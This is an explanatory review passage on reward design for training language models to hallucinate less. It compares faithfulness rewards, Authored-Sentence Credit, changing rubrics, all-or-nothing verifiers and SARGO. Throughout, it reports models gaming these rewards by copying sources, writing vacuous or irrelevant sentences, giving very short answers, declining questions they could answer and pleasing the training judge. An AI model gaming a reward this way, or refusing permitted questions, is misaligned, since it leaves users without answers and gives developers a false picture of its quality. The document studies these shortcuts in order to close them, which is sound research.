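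On TriviaQA, the model gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, so it can't have been declining indiscriminately. On the much harder SimpleQA, it stopped answering most questions. When it did answer, it was right about 12 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. That is still low, but the reward favored guessing whenever the chance of being right was above 10 percent.

Another of the models, MiMo-7B, learned to decline questions much faster than it learned to answer them correctly. In the first 40 steps of training, its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply while its accuracy barely rose, so stopping there would mainly have made the model more cautious.

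The researchers also tested the models on questions that have no answer. Qwen3-4B recognized 96.5 percent of those in one set, up from 53.9 percent. But the researchers used only the unanswerable questions from these sets, so we can't tell from this figure whether the model also declined similar questions that have an answer.

For long answers, their scoring favors refusals more strongly. They count a long answer as correct if every claim in it is true, so a refusal passes because it makes no claims. (An all-or-nothing reward that checks claims against retrieved documents also passes refusals unless it treats them separately.) On FActScore, which asks for biographies, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 5 to 44 percent. But it declined about 30 percent of the questions, so only about 14 of the 44 points came from answers with any content, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

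*On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that rewards information as well as accuracy. The model answers from memory, and a second model checks each statement against retrieved documents. The second model labels each statement correct, wrong or, if the documents can't settle it, "vague", with separate labels for right and wrong statements that the first model hedged. A further reward rises with the number and importance of the statements, to stop the model from declining most questions or giving very short answers. Vague statements still count against the model, so a true claim that the documents don't cover lowers the reward.

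### Which response serves the user

When a question is about the document itself and the document doesn't contain the answer, the model should decline to answer. A tenant who asks what notice period a lease requires needs to know that the lease doesn't mention one. Giving the usual period in other leases could mislead the tenant, even if the figure is accurate. The model can quote the closest clause, provided it says that the clause doesn't answer the question, since the tenant may otherwise mistake it for the answer.

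When someone asks a web-searching chatbot a general question, the retrieved passages are only a way to find the answer, so the model shouldn't decline just because one search failed. It should search again, or answer from memory and warn that the sources it found don't confirm the answer, so the user can decide whether to check. An ordinary faithfulness reward discourages answering from memory, even with this warning. A developer who wants that behavior needs a reward that recognizes the warning and separately checks whether the answer is true.

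For many questions, the source covers only part of the answer. If a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and who its chief engineer was, and the passage gives only the date, the model should give the date and add that the engineer's name isn't in the passage. A test that only lets the model answer or decline can't measure how well it does this.

The stakes should determine how sure a model must be before it answers from memory. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a missing one, so w in the formula should be large and the model should very rarely guess. A wrong suggestion does little harm to someone trying to remember the title of a film, while a refusal is no help to them. Training with a single reward for refusals sets one threshold for both cases, so the model also has to learn to tell from the prompt which situation it is in.

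## Whether a better reward removes the trade

Copying, needless refusals and padded answers all result from the reward rules. Someone who blames these problems on careless scoring can therefore argue that reducing fabrication need not increase copying. On this view, developers should write a rule that gives the shortcuts no reward, so that the model has to improve its own sentences.

The KL and copy penalties did not remove the trade, but both were added to the ordinary reward, which still gave credit to refusals and empty sentences. Pham and colleagues instead changed which sentences can earn credit.

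### Credit for authored sentences

Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, keeps GRPO, the checker and a KL penalty. A program splits each sampled answer into sentences and puts every sentence through three tests:

- *Copying.* If at least half of the sentence is copied, by the five-word rule, it earns 0.
- *Vacuity.* If the checker accepts the sentence based on the question alone, it earns 0.
- *Support.* The checker estimates the probability p that the passages support the sentence. At 0.5 or below, the sentence earns 0. Above that, its credit is 1 − (ln p ÷ ln 0.5).

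The formula gives a credit of 0.58 when p is 0.75, 0.85 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 1. A sentence the checker barely accepts therefore earns much less credit than one with p near 1.

The method also compares individual sentences, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole answers. It pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question, subtracts the average credit from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation. Each sentence gets its own advantage, whatever else is in its answer.

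This example reuses the Golden Gate Bridge passage, with the question "When was the Golden Gate Bridge built?" To keep the arithmetic short, the group has only two answers, A with three sentences and B with two. The checker's probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage | Advantage with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937." | copied | 0 | −0.8 | +1 |
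| A2: "The Golden Gate Bridge was built." | vacuous | 0 | −0.8 | +1 |
| A3: "Work on it must have started around 1933." | supported, p = 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.1 | +1 |
| B1: "Construction lasted four years and ended in 1937." | supported, p = 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.3 | −1 |
| B2: "Joseph Strauss designed it." | unsupported | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |

The five credits have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives the advantages in the fourth column. With the ordinary reward, answer A scores 1 because the checker accepts all three sentences, and answer B scores 0.5. Training would then encourage the quotation and the empty sentence and discourage B1, the best sentence of the five. Authored-Sentence Credit reverses this, but it also discourages A1, which is accurate and helps to answer the question.

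A sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earned credit. Training therefore never directly reinforces a sentence that the tests catch, but the proof doesn't cover faulty sentences that they miss.

### Fewer errors with less copying

Pham and colleagues trained the same two Qwen and two Llama models on ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and three others, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. In the median combination, the error rate of authored sentences fell by 38 percent, and a second checker, also not used in training, found 46 percent more supported authored sentences per answer.

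The table gives averages over the five datasets, before and after training.

| Model | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 97 → 109 | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 104 → 111 | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 50 → 55 | 4.7% → 0.7% |
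| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 53 → 56 | 4.3% → 2.5% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a faithfulness reward can work without encouraging copying, because both copying and errors fell. The answers as a whole also usually became more reliable, even though riskier sentences replaced safe quotations. When the second checker scored every sentence, including copied ones, the unsupported share fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

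The models also did not get around the copying limit by copying just under it or by staying very close to the passages. The share of their authored sentences with a copy share just below one half fell from 11.3 percent before training to 9.2 percent after, and the typical sentence was no more similar to its nearest passage sentence. When the researchers sorted authored sentences into thirds by that similarity, the trained models made fewer errors in 58 of 60 comparisons.

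Two annotators who didn't know which model had written each sentence confirmed the improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one randomly chosen authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after. They found 33.2 percent of the earlier sentences unsupported and 24.8 percent of the later ones (p = 0.01). The error rate fell by a quarter, compared with 38 percent by the judge's figures for the same model and dataset (27.9 and 17.4 percent). With 250 pairs, that gap may be due to chance, but the judge missed some errors that people noticed.

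### Whether readers get better answers

The same judge also compared whole answers and was told not to count quotation for or against them. The table shows its verdicts alongside the other measures. Most columns are averages over all 20 combinations. The fourth row shows a reward that scores each sentence separately but doesn't test for copying or vacuity. "Reference points" are the key points of the reference answers in the three datasets that have them. A tie counts as half a win.

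| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences | Copy share | Wins against starting model | Reference points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 1.6 | 34% | – | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness reward with KL penalty | 9.0% | 1.4 | 35% | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| The same with a copy penalty | 9.1% | 1.5 | 15% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| Separate reward for each sentence | 8.3% | 1.6 | 39% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
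| Authored-Sentence Credit | 8.8% | 2.3 | 24% | 51.0% | 46.8% |

A second judge from another company put Authored-Sentence Credit at 49.1 percent against the starting model. The judges therefore rated its answers about as good as the starting model's, and better than answers from models trained with the two penalties. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the starting model's in 12, with 41 ties, a lead too small to rule out chance.

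Rewarding each sentence separately is a serious alternative to Authored-Sentence Credit. Models trained with it made slightly fewer errors in the sentences they wrote themselves, and the judge preferred Authored-Sentence Credit in only 51.5 percent of comparisons. Error rates make a model that copies more look more accurate, since it may quote the claims it would otherwise have got wrong. Still, someone who doesn't mind quotation would lose little by using the simpler reward. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit applications where readers prefer exact quotations.

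The rise in supported authored sentences also overstates what readers gained, because some of those sentences replaced copied ones that carried the same information. On ASQA, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the responses stayed within one percentage point of the starting model's for all four models, and coverage of the reference points rose by less than two percentage points.

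### What each part contributes

Pham and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B to see which ones mattered. Without the copying test, the copy share rose to 33 percent, from 28 percent before training. The average error rate of authored sentences was slightly lower than with the full method (2.5 percent against 2.9), but the model wrote fewer supported sentences of its own.

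Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13 to 19 percent, and the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. Replacing the graded formula with full credit for every sentence above the threshold raised the error rate on all five datasets.

When the researchers stopped comparing sentences with sentences and went back to one advantage for the whole answer, but kept the three tests, the copy share was 25 percent, still below the starting model's. The error rate rose on four of the five datasets. The copying therefore seems to stop because quotations earn no credit, while comparing sentences mainly makes the model's own sentences more accurate.

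Most of these variants were trained only once. Two runs of the full method on this model gave error rates of 4.5 and 3.4 percent on ASQA, so a difference of about a point between variants is weak evidence that one is better.

### Shortcuts that remain

The copying test still counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. When asked about the causes of irritable bowel syndrome, the trained Llama-3.1-8B repeated a list from one passage in the same order and changed "increased sensitivity to pain" to "hypersensitivity to pain". It also wrote that these factors can cause the condition, although the passage reports only a belief that they do. The judge counted the sentence as supported.

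Rewording of this kind gets as much reward as combining two sources or drawing a conclusion. But Worledge and colleagues found that readers gained most from condensing, combining and inference, and only slightly from paraphrase. Pham and colleagues didn't measure how often their models did any of these things, so we don't know whether the models became better at synthesis.

None of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant. When someone asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly distinguished California's own lottery, which the state doesn't tax, from lotteries elsewhere. But it added that jackpot winners can choose between a cash payout and an annuity, which has nothing to do with the tax rate. The reward gives such a sentence full credit if the passages support it.

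The method also discourages justified refusals. A sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer" needs no evidence beyond the question, so it usually fails the vacuity test and gets the lowest advantage in its group. That helps explain why the trained models answered most of the questions that the starting models had rightly declined. Their responses to those questions were mostly sentences that the passages supported but that didn't answer the question (the error rate was 5.5 percent). Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, like the training that Song and colleagues designed.

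### Criteria that change during training

A developer who writes the tests in advance has to foresee each shortcut. Shao and colleagues instead look for new shortcuts during training. Their eight-billion-parameter model, DR Tulu, searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations.

Before training, a language model searches for documents on each question and uses them to write an initial rubric. At every training step, DR Tulu writes several reports on the question. The rubric writer, GPT-4.1, compares the reports, then adds positive criteria for strengths that the current rubric misses and negative criteria for faults. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges how well each report meets each criterion. The program then drops added criteria on which all the reports scored the same and, from the remaining added criteria, keeps those that best distinguish the reports.

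Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a fault a negative criterion could suppress. During part of its training, DR Tulu also received a citation reward, which rises when the cited text supports a claim and is relevant to it. A claim copied from the cited text meets both conditions.

However, they don't report how much DR Tulu copied or whether its rubrics ever included a criterion against copying. They demonstrate negative criteria on a different fault. They trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, and some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The rubric writer added criteria against irrelevant code, and the model then produced less of it than a model trained with a fixed rubric.

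The rule for dropping criteria may also be a weakness. If every report on a question copies heavily, they all score the same on a criterion against copying, so the program removes it. The method can therefore discourage copying only while some reports avoid it. Pham and colleagues' copying test has a similar limit, since it has nothing to reinforce when every sentence in a group is a quotation, but it doesn't rely on a language model to detect the problem.

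Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four tests of long reports from 53.9 to 65.6, close to OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Compared with the initial rubrics alone, the changing criteria added at most two points. Shao and colleagues found that the versions with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside tests, and they suspect some had learned to suit the judge used in training.

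### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a much simpler rule. A verifier model checks a whole answer against web documents and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The model in training answers from memory, without seeing the documents, so it has no source text to copy. The method is meant to improve factuality, and "I don't know" scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

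The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The middle row uses the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. AlpacaEval tests responses to open-ended requests, and the last column averages it with nine other tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
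| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The model became more selective. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55.2 percent, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent.

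The exp(R ÷ β) formula for the optimum under a KL penalty helps explain why the model kept its skills. When R can only be 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose the starting model gives 30 percent of its probability to the right answer, 3 percent to "I don't know" and the rest to wrong answers. Removing the wrong answers leaves about 91 percent for the right answer and 9 percent for the refusal. If the right answer had started at only 1 percent, the refusal would end up with 75 percent. The model therefore learns to decline mainly on questions it rarely answered correctly, if it sometimes declined them before training.

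By the same reasoning, the rule doesn't prevent short answers. If the starting model almost never writes a long answer without a mistake, most of its error-free answers will be short. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model exploited the reward by giving very brief answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training when a version lost more than 10 percent on any of the ten tests, which partly explains why the model kept its skills.

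If the source text were in the prompt, an all-or-nothing rule might encourage copying more than the ordinary faithfulness reward. At the error rates in RAGTruth's human labels, and if errors are independent, ten authored sentences have a 27 percent chance of all being sound, compared with 83 percent for ten copied ones. Copying everything would therefore triple the expected reward under the all-or-nothing rule, but raise the ordinary reward by only about a tenth.

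### Precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* keeps partial credit and adds terms against the shortcuts it invites. If an answer contains T checkable claims and a web search supports F of them, the reward is

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third tests relevance and general quality. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, since a single correct claim earns 0.5 and thirty correct claims earn 0.97.

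The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different reward weights. They set μ, the weight on relevance, to 0.1 whenever they included it, which makes the judge's preference count about as much as three more correct claims in an answer with thirty claims.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
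| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The judge liked the version with the highest precision least. An early model showed how this can happen. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points and removed the loss in the judge's assessment. Adding a detail term as well made the answers longer, but the judge again liked them less, and the main model leaves that term out.

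The two methods suggest different causes of the same problem. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes the drop on AlpacaEval to partial credit, but the reward in its middle row seems to have lacked the relevance term that restored the judge's preference here. Nobody has compared the all-or-nothing rule with a reward that combines precision and relevance, so we can't tell whether partial credit itself is harmful.

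Omission needs a different remedy, because an answer can be precise and relevant and still leave out something important. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses omission in models that describe images, using a list of the objects in each training image. If a description covers fewer of those objects than the starting model's description did, its credit for accuracy shrinks in proportion. For example, if the starting model's description included four of five objects and the new one includes two, the new one gets half the credit. Further terms penalize lost coverage directly and discourage very short or repetitive descriptions.

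With the full reward, the share of nonexistent objects in Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions fell from 8.0 to 3.9 percent on one test, and coverage rose slightly, from 74.2 to 76.2 percent. Without the term that penalizes short and repetitive text, that share fell further, to 1.7 percent, but coverage fell to 58.0 percent. A developer who looked only at hallucination would have chosen this second model, which is worse because it leaves out much more. This kind of reward is harder to apply to text, because nobody has a complete list of what a good answer should mention.

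### What still depends on the checker

Two of the three tests in Authored-Sentence Credit depend on a checker; the test for copying does not. Training therefore reinforces any subtly wrong paraphrase the checker accepts and discourages any sound inference it rejects. On sentences that people had labeled, the checker had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect checker 1. The judge used to measure the results scored 0.81.

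The reward may penalize inference across sources most. When the passages are long, the program splits them into chunks and uses the checker's highest score for any one chunk. A conclusion that needs facts from two chunks could score low against both, even though readers would value it.

The graded credit also gives more reward to sentences the checker scores with high confidence, and checkers are more likely to accept sentences that stay close to the source. The models' answers didn't move closer to the passages in one pass over the training questions, but longer training could still push them that way, much as it brought out the faults of medical rubrics.

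The other methods have the same dependence in different forms. A verifier that checks only for contradictions passes an invented detail that none of its documents mention. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used different models for training and evaluation, but the same procedure for extracting and checking claims, and it included no human evaluation. Li and colleagues could check objects against a list, but their accuracy score ignores mistakes about anything else, such as what the objects are doing. All of the text methods would also give wrong results if a source were false, because they check answers only against documents.

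| Reward | What earns credit | Shortcut it closes | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faithfulness reward | Any sentence the source text supports | Unsupported additions | Copying, vacuous sentences, short answers, refusals |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | Supported, informative sentences in the model's own words | Verbatim copying, vacuous sentences, needless refusals | Close paraphrase, irrelevant details, answering when the passages don't cover the question |
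| DR Tulu's changing rubrics | Meeting criteria that a model revises during training | Faults that the rubric writer notices in some of the reports | Faults that all the reports share, and pleasing the judge |
| All or nothing | An answer with no detected contradiction | Padding with true statements | Claims no document addresses, and very short answers if the KL penalty is weak |
| Precision and relevance | Supported claims, with a bonus if a judge prefers the answer | True but irrelevant statements | Omitting facts the judge doesn't miss, and pleasing the judge |
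| SARGO (images) | Accurate objects, with less credit if coverage falls | Leaving objects out | Errors about anything other than the listed objects |
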